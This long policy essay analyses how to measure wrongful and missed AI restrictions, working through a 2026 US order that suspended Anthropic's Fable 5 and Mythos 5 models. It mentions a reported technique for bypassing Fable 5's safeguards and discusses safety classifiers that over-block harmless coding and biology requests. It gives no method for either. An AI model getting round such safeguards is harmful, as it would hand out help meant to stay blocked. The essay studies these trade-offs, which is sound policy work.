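# Estimating the false positive and false negative rates of AI risk restrictions

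## The four outcomes of a restriction, and which of them a regulator sees

Governments and AI companies restrict AI to reduce the harm that people can do with it or that an AI system might do on its own. Here, a restriction is any decision that blocks, limits or delays an AI system, a request, a user or a release because of risk. Decisions about what to restrict can go wrong by stopping something harmless or by letting something dangerous through. To know whether a set of restrictions is too strict or too loose, a regulator needs to estimate how often each mistake happens, and both are hard to count. Drug regulators and online platforms have been trying to measure the same two errors for longer. Drug regulators can refuse a good drug or approve a bad one, and platforms can delete an innocent post or leave a harmful one up.

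### What gets restricted

Most restrictions on AI are blocked requests. Companies screen what users type and what the model writes back with safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that flag suspicious text and then block it or send it elsewhere. Anthropic offers the same underlying Claude model under two names, Fable and Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. At its release in June 2026, the earlier Fable 5 had safeguards that passed queries on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

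A company can also ban the account behind the requests, as Anthropic does with users it judges to have broken its rules. The ban stops everything else that person might have asked, whether harmful or harmless.

A developer can also impose a larger restriction by withholding a whole model. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (the most capable ones) until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying the classifiers had fallen short of the standard such models need.

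Governments mostly restrict through licences. A US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers the advanced chips on which AI runs. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies that cannot buy the chips from using them remotely in data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered buyers. A licence requirement is not a ban,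 since the agency may grant the licence, but a harmless project can still lose months waiting for approval.

### Four outcomes and four rates

In each of these cases, the authority either restricts or allows something that is either dangerous or harmless, so there are four possible outcomes. The table shows them for an invented example in which 1,000,000 requests reach a model, 1 in 10,000 is dangerous, and the classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones.

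| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Correct restriction (TP): 95 | Wrongful restriction, or false positive (FP): 9,999 | 10,094 |
| Allowed | Missed danger, or false negative (FN): 5 | Correct permission (TN): 989,901 | 989,906 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The letters are the usual statistical shorthand for true and false positives and negatives, where "positive" means that the authority treated the case as dangerous. Four rates follow from them:

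- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of all harmless cases that the authority restricts. Here it is 9,999 / 999,900, or 1%.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of all dangerous cases that the authority allows. Here it is 5 / 100, or 5%.
- Wrongful share = FP / (FP + TP), the share of restrictions that were wrong. Here it is 9,999 / 10,094, or about 99%. Statisticians call this the false discovery rate.
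- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all cases, the share of cases that are dangerous before any screening. Here it is 0.01%.

So a classifier that is right about 99% of harmless requests is still wrong about 99% of the requests it blocks, because harmless requests outnumber dangerous ones by 9,999 to 1. The 1% of harmless requests it blocks far outnumber the 95% of dangerous requests it catches. People often confuse the two figures, and the confusion can help either side of an argument, since a company can truthfully report that it blocks only 1% of harmless requests even when its critics are right that nearly all the requests it blocks are harmless.

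The wrongful share also changes with the base rate, even if the classifier stays the same. In a riskier group of users, where 1 request in 100 is dangerous, the same classifier makes 9,500 correct blocks and 9,900 wrongful ones, so the wrongful share falls to 51%. To reach a similar share with the original group, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%. A wrongful share measured on one product or group of users therefore can't be applied to another.

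The table classes every case as dangerous or harmless, but which of these a case is depends partly on what the person could have done otherwise. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues discussed a widely reported exercise in which chatbots gave students pointers towards making a pandemic virus, and found that browsing Wikipedia gave substantially similar pointers. That comparison dates from around 2023 and today's models are far more capable, so it is poor evidence about current danger. It still illustrates why the definition matters, because if "dangerous" means "adds to the harm that would have happened anyway", some alarming requests belong in the harmless column.

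### What the log leaves out

A regulator looking at the company's log of those million requests would see only the table's row totals, 10,094 blocks and 989,906 permissions. The log would not show how many requests in each row were dangerous, and very different tables have the same totals. If 10,000 of the requests had been dangerous and the classifier had caught 5,000 of them, the log could look identical, but the false negative rate would be 50% instead of 5%, and about half of the blocks would have been correct.

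Statisticians and computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines for which cases the true answer becomes known. In the textbook example of bail, a judge may later learn whether a released defendant committed another crime, but never learns whether a jailed defendant would have committed one if released.

AI restrictions have the same problem, because nobody learns whether a blocked project would have done harm. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner who ask the same question about a virus produce identical log entries, and then both go away. Occasionally an authority lifts a restriction and the project goes ahead, as with the US export controls on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) traces those controls to a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards.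 When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier, so nobody saw what the original version would have done.

A regulator can learn that an allowed request was dangerous only if the person acts on what the model provided, the harm happens, and someone notices it, connects it to the AI system and reports it. If one in five missed dangers is reported, a regulator should expect one report from five misses, and has about a one in three chance of getting none. Even a regulator who somehow knew that 95 of the blocks were correct, and who received that one report, would estimate the false negative rate at about 1%, when the real figure is 5%.

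Synthetic biology went through a version of this on the scale of a whole field. As Guha and colleagues recount, a company announced in 2010 that it had made the first life form to come "out of a computer", Congress held a hearing, and some people called for limits on access to the know-how. The feared attacks did not come, and the amateur biology movement turned out to be far more benign than either its supporters or its opponents had believed. Nobody could have learned that about the amateurs if governments had shut them down. The same absence of attacks would then have looked like proof that the ban was working. (A quiet decade doesn't show that the danger was zero, either. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year stays away for ten years about four times in five.)

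### Millions of small decisions, or a handful of large ones

How much of this a regulator can repair depends a good deal on the number of decisions, and there are plenty of decisions about requests. If expert reviewers can tell which blocks were right, a random sample of 1,000 blocks from the example would be enough to estimate the wrongful share to within about 0.6 percentage points.

The false positive rate is easier still to bound, because when danger is rare, almost everything the classifier blocks is harmless. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If dangerous sessions were a tiny fraction of the total, the false positive rate per session cannot have been much above 5%, and a regulator can work this out without reviewing any blocks. The rate per request could be much lower. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1% of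 harmless requests, and each request is an independent draw, a harmless session of 50 requests has about a 40% chance of at least one block. Two companies could therefore publish very different false positive rates for the same classifier if one counted requests and the other counted sessions.

Missed dangers are much harder to find. With only five among 989,906 permissions, reviewers who read 10,000 permissions at random would find none about 95% of the time.

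A million requests also provide fewer than a million independent pieces of evidence, because a single decision about the classifier's threshold can cause thousands of blocks. Errors also tend to cluster. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the model's new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so a sample with too few programmers would understate its false positive rate.

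Error rates are harder to estimate for model releases because a regulator rules on so few of them. Suppose a regulator rules on five frontier models in a year and, as far as anyone can later tell, gets all five right. A regulator that is wrong 45% of the time would still do that one year in twenty. A single mistake would raise the yearly error rate from zero to 20%, and neither figure would be a reliable estimate of how often the regulator is wrong. Adding more years of data has limited value, because next year's models will be more capable and have different safeguards, so the decisions aren't repeated draws from the same pool. A plain count also gives every error the same weight. If Anthropic's pause on general release turns out to have been unnecessary, it will count as one false positive, even though everyone who would have used the models went without them.

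Export licensing falls somewhere between the two. The November chip rule is a single large decision, and an agency can't calculate a rate from one case. The individual applications under it are smaller decisions that the agency can count and compare once enough have come in, but it can't tell from that count whether the rule itself should exist.

### When a restriction is worth its errors

For the large decisions, then, the useful question is whether each one was reasonable given what the authority knew at the time. There is a simple rule for that, and it serves equally well for deciding where to set a classifier. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, C_wrong the cost of restricting something harmless, and C_miss the cost of allowing something dangerous. Restricting carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, and allowing carries an expected cost of p × C_miss. Restricting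 is cheaper when

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss).

If a missed danger does 9 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, the authority should restrict anything with more than a 10% chance of being dangerous. If it does 999 times as much harm, the threshold drops to 0.1%.

The rule makes the 99% wrongful share in the example look less damning. Of the 10,094 requests that the classifier flags, 95 are dangerous, which is 0.94%. Blocking them all is worthwhile if a missed danger does more than about 105 times as much harm as a wrongful block. That condition is not demanding when a miss means a serious cyberattack and a wrongful block means that a programmer gets an answer from a slightly weaker model. Developers do reason like this. Anthropic said that it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. When a developer deliberately blocks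 probably harmless requests as a safety margin, to miss fewer dangerous ones, the harmless ones still count as false positives in the table. Each is a mistake about an individual request, but the policy of blocking them may still be sound.

However, widening a safety margin quickly increases the number of harmless requests blocked for each additional dangerous one caught. A classifier gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold blocks more harmless and dangerous requests alike. If the scores of the two kinds of request follow bell curves of equal width, cutting the false negative rate in the example from 5% to 1% would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The classifier would then catch four more dangerous requests and wrongly block about 40,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 10,000 for each extra catch. At the original threshold, it catches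 95 dangerous requests and wrongly blocks about 105 harmless ones for each. Someone who thinks a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block should therefore want the classifier, but with its original threshold.

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, applies this reasoning to AI policy using signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a real signal from noise. Advocates of precaution argue that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay protective measures, and advocates of innovation argue that regulators must count what society loses when they hold a technology back. Kaivanto claims that the moderate versions of both principles are compatible, because both require regulators to count in full the harm from mistakenly stopping an innovation and the harm from mistakenly letting it spread. Only the extreme versions, which treat one of these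 harms as beyond any trade-off, contradict each other.

His condition is more general than the rule above. In the notation of the table, the authority should restrict when the likelihood ratio of the evidence exceeds

(share harmless / share dangerous) × (C_FP − C_TN) / (C_FN − C_TP).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the case is dangerous than if it is harmless. For a flag in the example, it is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Each C is the cost of one of the four outcomes. If correct decisions have no cost, C_TN and C_TP are zero and the condition reduces to the simple rule.

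Even correct decisions often involve some loss. Suppose one company blocks an attacker, who then moves to another company's model and carries on. The block was correct, but most of the harm happens anyway, so C_TP is nearly as large as C_FN and the case for restricting is much weaker. Kaivanto makes a similar point about any new hazard that a precaution creates. His example is the phase-out of ozone-depleting chemicals, some of whose substitutes turned out to be toxic in animal tests. He also argues that where permission is irreversible, allowing something too early removes the chance to decide later with better evidence, and that this loss belongs in C_FN.

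The same mathematics shows when screening is pointless. In the example, if a miss is less than about 105 times as bad as a wrongful block, the best policy is to allow everything, flagged or not. If it is more than about 198,000 times as bad, the best policy is to block everything, because even the requests that pass the classifier are too risky. The classifier is worth using only between those two figures. Kaivanto calls the extremes green-lighting and red-lighting, with a range for waiting and monitoring in between. That middle range narrows as the evidence weakens, and disappears when the evidence is no better than a coin toss. The decision then depends entirely on the base rate and on how people weigh the two errors. He expects polarisation in that case, with one camp calling for an end to all restrictions on AI and the other for shutting down AI development. A public that has stopped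 trusting the science is in the same position, even when good evidence exists.

One remedy is the regulatory sandbox, a trial of limited length and scale supervised by a regulator. It limits the harm from a miss while the regulator learns how good the evidence is and how bad each kind of error would be. Kaivanto thinks this works for particular applications but not for general-purpose models. Their uses are open-ended, so nobody can list all the ways a decision might go wrong or judge how bad each would be. Even for narrower systems, he expects interest groups to fight over the values assigned to each error.

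This objection may be less serious than it sounds for blocked requests. Two people who disagree widely about how bad a missed cyberattack is can still agree to block the flagged requests, as long as both think it is more than 105 times as bad as a wrongful block. But the regulator can only calculate that threshold after estimating the hit rate, the false positive rate and the base rate. For the release of a new frontier model, the regulator has no record of similar cases to estimate them from, and the probability of danger is itself a matter of expert judgement.

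## When a withdrawn restriction counts as a mistake

When an authority lifts a restriction after a few weeks, the reversal alone doesn't show whether the restriction was a mistake. Critics usually take it as proof that the restriction was wrong from the start, while officials reply that the restriction served its purpose. A regulator has to know why each reversal happened before it can use reversals to estimate how often it restricts harmless things.

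### Needless restrictions and bad decisions

People who call a restriction a mistake may mean that the authority judged badly on the evidence it had, that the restricted thing turned out to be harmless, or that the rule behind the decision was bad. A restriction can be a mistake in one of these senses but not the others.

Under the cost rule, restricting can be the right decision even when the restriction will probably prove needless. Suppose a missed danger does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful restriction, so that restricting breaks even at a 1% probability of danger. In 100 cases at exactly that probability, restricting them all is expected to stop 99 harmless projects, a loss of 99 units, and allowing them all is expected to let through one danger, also a loss of 99 units. At any higher probability, restricting is the better choice, even though just above 1% about 99 in 100 restrictions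 will prove needless. At 2%, restricting halves the expected loss, from 198 units to 98, but about 98 of the 100 restrictions are still needless. An authority that correctly restricts at the 1% line has about a 60% chance of making 50 needless restrictions in a row, and by then few people would believe its warnings.

A bad decision can also have a good result, as when an official shuts down a project on a baseless rumour and happens to stop a real attack.

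People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked students to rate decisions such as a doctor's choice to operate on a patient. The students rated the same choice as better if told that the patient had survived than if told that he had died, although the doctor had the same information in both cases. A reviewer who knows that a banned model was harmless will probably judge the official who banned it too harshly.

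If officials write down, before they act, how likely they think the danger is, what evidence they have and how much harm each error would do, a reviewer can judge their reasoning without relying on the outcome. If they make enough decisions, the reviewer can also check whether about 1 in 100 of the cases they gave a 1% chance of being dangerous were dangerous, though only among cases that they allowed or later released.

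The rule itself needs to be checked separately from how officials apply it. A government might require a licence for any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. If an official misreads a developer's figures and delays a model below the limit, that is an application error. If the official reads the figures correctly and a harmless model waits six months because computing power is a poor guide to danger, that is a rule error. Better training for officials would prevent only the first error.

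### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US order of June 2026 is a hard test for these distinctions, because the people involved disagree about nearly all of it.

Anthropic released both models on 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Two days later Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information about software vulnerabilities. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also contacted officials. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the models. This covered Anthropic's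 own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons for the order, and these do not all describe the same danger. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which relies on a copy seen by Reuters. He did not explain which military uses the models made possible, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both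 his account and Anthropic's. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official attributes the order to the company's "recklessness", while a source close to Anthropic denies that the company ever refused a fix.

Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the White House had another reason for the order, a suspicion that a China-linked group already had access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said nobody from the White House had raised this with the company. Outsiders cannot check the suspicion, but if it was well founded, the case for the order was much stronger than the public argument about the bypass suggests.

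#### Judged on the evidence of 12 June

Anthropic's defence rests mainly on a comparison with other models. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, and all eight models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

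If this is right, it weakens the case for the order, as Kaivanto's condition implies when attackers can switch to another model. For example, if 90% of the harm would happen anyway through other companies' models, the order would prevent only a tenth of it. With the 99-to-1 ratio used above, the probability of danger needed to justify the order would then rise from 1% to about 9%.

However, the comparison shows only that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained, and a more determined user might have obtained more from the bypass. Administration officials told FOX Business that the bypass gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic denies that the bypass exposed any capability unique to Mythos, but the tests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report. A fairer test would apply the bypass to the original Fable 5 on tasks that Mythos 5 can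 do and weaker models cannot.

Anthropic is also an interested party. It had a model to sell, and it chose the comparison models and ran the tests. It showed Amazon's report to an outside expert it had picked, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, and that the researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts then signed a letter supporting the company, according to iTnews. Their support is some independent evidence that this kind of help is routine for defenders, but it doesn't replace testing the model.

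Anthropic says that before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards and found no universal bypass, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew of the planned release and did not object. Three days later, the government wanted the model removed. A new report can justify such a change, but officials should weigh it against the earlier testing.

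Officials should also be judged on the evidence they could have obtained quickly and easily before acting, not only on what they already had. Anthropic told them on the day that other models could do the same, and it had run at least a first comparison by that evening. Officials could have checked the claim within hours, and perhaps they did. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed there had been no interagency review, which he said this kind of letter did not require.

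In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the best argument for acting at once, which is that a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative move because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical merits for later. But while users lose only 18 days of the model, the authority prevents only the attacks that would have come in those 18 days or from what attackers learned in them. So the suspension's brevity doesn't lower the probability needed to justify the order. The argument works if attackers were likely to rush to use the model in those first days, or if officials were going to learn something important before many users suffered. On the public record, the decision was at best poorly documented. Whether it was also wrong depends on an evaluation that the government has not released.

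#### A bad rule, or a rule badly applied

Critics of the order disagreed about what was wrong with it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that dangerous models probably need government oversight and that a licensing regime might be necessary, but calls this decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. That describes an application error, or a decision made without a rule. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects to the rule too. It argues that export controls depend on physical goods that inspectors can track, whereas an online model has no shipment to inspect and any American user can pass its answers to a foreigner.

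Anthropic's own position is closer to Transformer's. It wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. But it also argued that a rule of recalling models over one narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases if applied to every company. This argument is sound within limits, because if testers can find a narrow bypass in practically every model, harmless or dangerous, then finding one is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, likewise thinks that demanding perfect safeguards may be incompatible with having useful frontier models.

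Officials, however, seem to have meant a narrower rule. One told Axios that other models did not count as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. Under that rule, a bypass matters only in a model above the bar, which few models reach, so the order would not have halted the industry. If the bypass didn't give access to abilities above the bar, Commerce misapplied a defensible rule. But nobody had published the rule beforehand. Without a written rule, officials can describe it afterwards in whatever way fits the case, so a reviewer can't tell a rule error from an application error.

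### Why Commerce lifted the order

Commerce let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and removed the licence requirement for both models on 30 June. It may have done so because officials realised that the danger had been small all along, because Anthropic had made the models safer, or because the two sides had agreed terms that had little to do with the bypass.

#### Error corrected

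Anthropic's comparison with weaker models supports the idea that Commerce corrected an error. So does the company's account of the return, which says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, there was less danger for the order to remove. But only Anthropic reports this view, and a published CAISI assessment would be much stronger evidence.

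No official has admitted an error, and Kessler defended the order in July, more than two weeks after it ended. A court will not settle the question soon either. Legion LegalTech, a customer that sued over the order on 23 June, dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A government that lifts a restriction early can prevent a ruling on whether the restriction was lawful.

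#### Danger reduced

Commerce presented the reversal as a response to reduced risk. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that appropriate safeguards were in place, and *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that an updated evaluation of diversion risk supported the full withdrawal four days later. By then, Anthropic had trained the new classifier that brought extra false alarms for programmers. Anthropic says this classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that soon after the model's return, users complained of tighter limits on coding tasks and of blocks on basic biology questions.

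How much danger the classifier removed is uncertain, and Anthropic's own evidence makes it more so. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If that comparison holds, a person using Amazon's technique now gets much the same help from the older model, and the classifier has bought little safety at a real cost to programmers. If the classifier did remove a serious danger, then Fable 5 must have been giving away something that Opus 4.8 could not, and the comparison was incomplete. Anthropic can't easily claim both that the bypass was trivial and that fixing it made the world much safer. (It mostly claims that the bypass was trivial, and presents the fix as extra caution.)

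Mythos 5 also fits this explanation poorly. The new classifier belongs to Fable 5, yet Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the models than if they worried mainly about the flaw in Fable 5's safeguards, because they had approved the first users to return. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that it was unclear exactly how Anthropic had addressed the concerns about the bypass.

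#### Terms negotiated

The clearest documentary evidence suggests that the order was lifted through negotiation. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter seen by Reuters in which Lutnick gave Anthropic's commitments as grounds for lifting the order. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its promises. Anthropic also announced further commitments, including early government access to its most capable models, dedicated staff, and computing power for government testing and research.

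Some of these promises would reduce the risk from Fable 5, but others concern models that did not yet exist, so they could not have made Fable 5 safer in June. A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. This suggests that officials cared about the company's conduct as well as the model's abilities, although a developer's refusal to fix a flaw also increases the risk.

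Both sides had reasons to settle, whatever the facts were. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares after investors had valued it at $965 billion. Open hostility from the government could have spoiled the sale. Rozenshtein observes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. The two sides were already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and some critics saw the order as a continuation of that dispute. Sacks denied any connection. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, which counts against the idea that the order was only a way to punish Anthropic.

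More than one of these explanations may be true. Commerce could have overestimated the danger, realized this within a week, and kept the order in place until it had extracted some useful commitments. Based on public information, I would give the most weight to the commitments, since Lutnick cited them as the reason, and leave open whether the original order was a mistake.

#### Evidence that would settle it

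Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for much of the missing evidence on 18 June, in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order, the results of testing other models to the same standard, and the criteria for lifting the order. Dated copies of those documents would do much to show whether the order was a mistake. If CAISI had found by mid-June that the bypass gave users no more capability than GPT-5.5 did, and the order stayed in place for two more weeks, Commerce had made an error and was using the order to bargain. The order reduced a danger if CAISI had found a real gap between Fable 5 and weaker models and the new classifier closed it.

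Anthropic could give independent testers the original version of Fable 5, with its original safeguards. The testers could then try the bypass on hard tasks against the old version, the new version and several rival models. Drafts of the agreement would show which promises officials asked for and when. If the next model with equal abilities and a similar flaw comes from another company, and officials leave it alone because that company has signed up to the same protocols, they probably restricted Fable 5 to get Anthropic to accept those protocols.

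### Sorting reversals by their reasons

A regime that wants to learn from its reversals needs a consistent way to record cases like this one. Four codes cover most of them:

- Error admitted: the authority states that it should not have imposed the restriction, or should have imposed a different one.
- Facts changed: the authority points to new evidence or new circumstances, such as a rival model with the same abilities.
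- Conditions met: the restricted party did something that the authority had asked for.
- Politics changed: a new government, a trade deal or a shift in priorities explains the reversal, and nobody offers new evidence about the danger.

"Facts changed" needs a second entry to distinguish two situations. A model may stop being dangerous because software companies patch the flaws it could exploit, and the restriction may have been correct until then. If researchers instead discover that the model was never dangerous, the restriction was a false positive from the start, even if the decision was reasonable. "Conditions met" also needs a second entry, recording whether the condition was relevant to the danger.

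Two people should use the documents to code each reversal without seeing each other's answers, and the regime should publish how often they disagree. A reversal can have more than one code, and some reversals will have to stay unexplained.

Admitted errors are easiest to find where admitting them does little harm to the developer. Fable 5 launched with some safeguards that users could not see. Within days Anthropic made them visible, and in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Anthropic regretted hiding the safeguards but kept them in place, so it would be wrong to code the case as a wrongful restriction. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a better example, a later change that the company made expressly to reduce false positives.

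Governments have more to lose by admitting a mistake, and the two big chip reversals of 2025 contain no such admission.

#### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It capped advanced chip exports country by country and put export controls on the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most capable closed models. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have "stifled American innovation".

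That is a claim of rule error, because the new administration thought the rule would cost too much even if officials applied it perfectly. It had no results to support this, since the rule's main requirements had never taken effect. The new administration had weighed the same two errors differently from the previous one, so the right code is "politics changed", and the case adds nothing to an estimate of how often chip restrictions affect harmless buyers.

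It isn't clear when the reversal happened. The Commerce Department announced it in a press release. A legal decision that appeared in the Senate record a year later (reproduced in Congress.wiki, 2026) held that the press release itself counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, the law that lets Congress overturn agency rules. In June 2026, Reddie described the licence requirement for model weights as one the agency was not currently enforcing. A coder working only from the published regulations might therefore miss the reversal.

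#### The H20 licence

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fit within earlier US limits. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the chip there. According to Nvidia's regulatory filing that month, the stated concern was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement over rare-earth magnets, and in August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

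The government kept the licence requirement but changed how it applied it, so the H20 case is a reversal in application rather than a reversal of the rule itself, as with the Diffusion Rule. The reasons for the H20 reversal are harder to code. The revenue share resembles "conditions met", but paying the US Treasury doesn't keep a chip out of a military supercomputer. The magnets suggest "politics changed". Officials also argued that Chinese firms such as Huawei were catching up, so refusing to sell would only give them the market. That would count as "facts changed" if someone showed that it had become true between April and July. I would code the case as politics first and an unrelated condition second, but another coder could reasonably disagree.

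| Reversal | Main code | Evidence of a wrongful restriction? |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguards, June 2026 | Error admitted | No, the admitted error was hiding them |
| Fable 5's biology safeguards, August 2026 | Error admitted | Yes, for many individual requests |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Conditions met, partly related to the danger | Possible, but unproven |
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Politics changed | None, as the main requirements never applied |
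| H20 licence, July and August 2025 | Politics changed; unrelated condition met | None either way |

With enough reversals, a regulator could use the codes to estimate a range for the share of reversed restrictions that were wrongful. Suppose an agency reverses 40 restrictions, and coders find 6 admitted errors, 10 cases where circumstances changed after the decision, and 24 where the original danger is unclear because the agency attached conditions to the reversal, acted for political reasons or gave no explanation. If the 10 were justified when the agency made them, then between 6 and 30 of the 40 were wrongful, or 15% to 75%. That range is too wide to be much use for setting policy, but it shows how much the agency could learn by explaining its reversals better. It also excludes wrongful restrictions that the agency never reversed.

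### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The same argument has gone on for longer in environmental regulation. Critics of precaution often claim that it produces many false alarms. Hansen and Tickner (2013) checked this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a European Environment Agency report that is mostly about the opposite error, early warnings that governments ignored. They collected 88 cases that someone had described as needless regulation and judged only 4 of them to be real false positives.

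A case qualified as a false positive only if a government took precautionary action and later evidence showed that the action was unnecessary. Most of the 88 cases did not qualify because the risk turned out to be real, scientists still disagreed about it, the government had never regulated despite the alarm, or reducing one risk had increased another. The four that qualified were the US response to swine flu in 1976, controls on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the reaction to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner concluded that fear of false positives was a poor reason to avoid precaution.

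This result is a strong check on the critics' examples. If people who think over-regulation is common put forward 88 cases and most do not qualify as false positives, they should be less confident. But 4 out of 88 is not a false positive rate, because the cases came from published complaints and interviews rather than from a sample of all the precautionary rules that governments had made. The review could not include needless rules that nobody wrote about, or products that companies gave up on before anyone had heard of them.

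The criteria also make a false positive hard to prove. Unresolved cases are not counted as false positives, although some of them must be harmless and the ban itself can keep a case unresolved. The Fable 5 order would probably be unresolved and so left out of the count. A risk can also be real but so small that restricting it does more harm than good. Such a restriction is a mistake under the cost rule, but the review would classify the case as a real risk, or as a trade-off if the restriction had caused a new danger.

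A different objection applies to the swine flu case, which counts as an error because of how things turned out. In early 1976 a new flu strain killed a young soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and some experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, and the government stopped the programme after some vaccinated people developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Even a small chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 could have justified making the vaccine. Vaccinating tens of millions of people is harder to defend, because the virus had not spread beyond one army base and the government could have stockpiled the doses and waited.

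## What appeal and overturn counts can show

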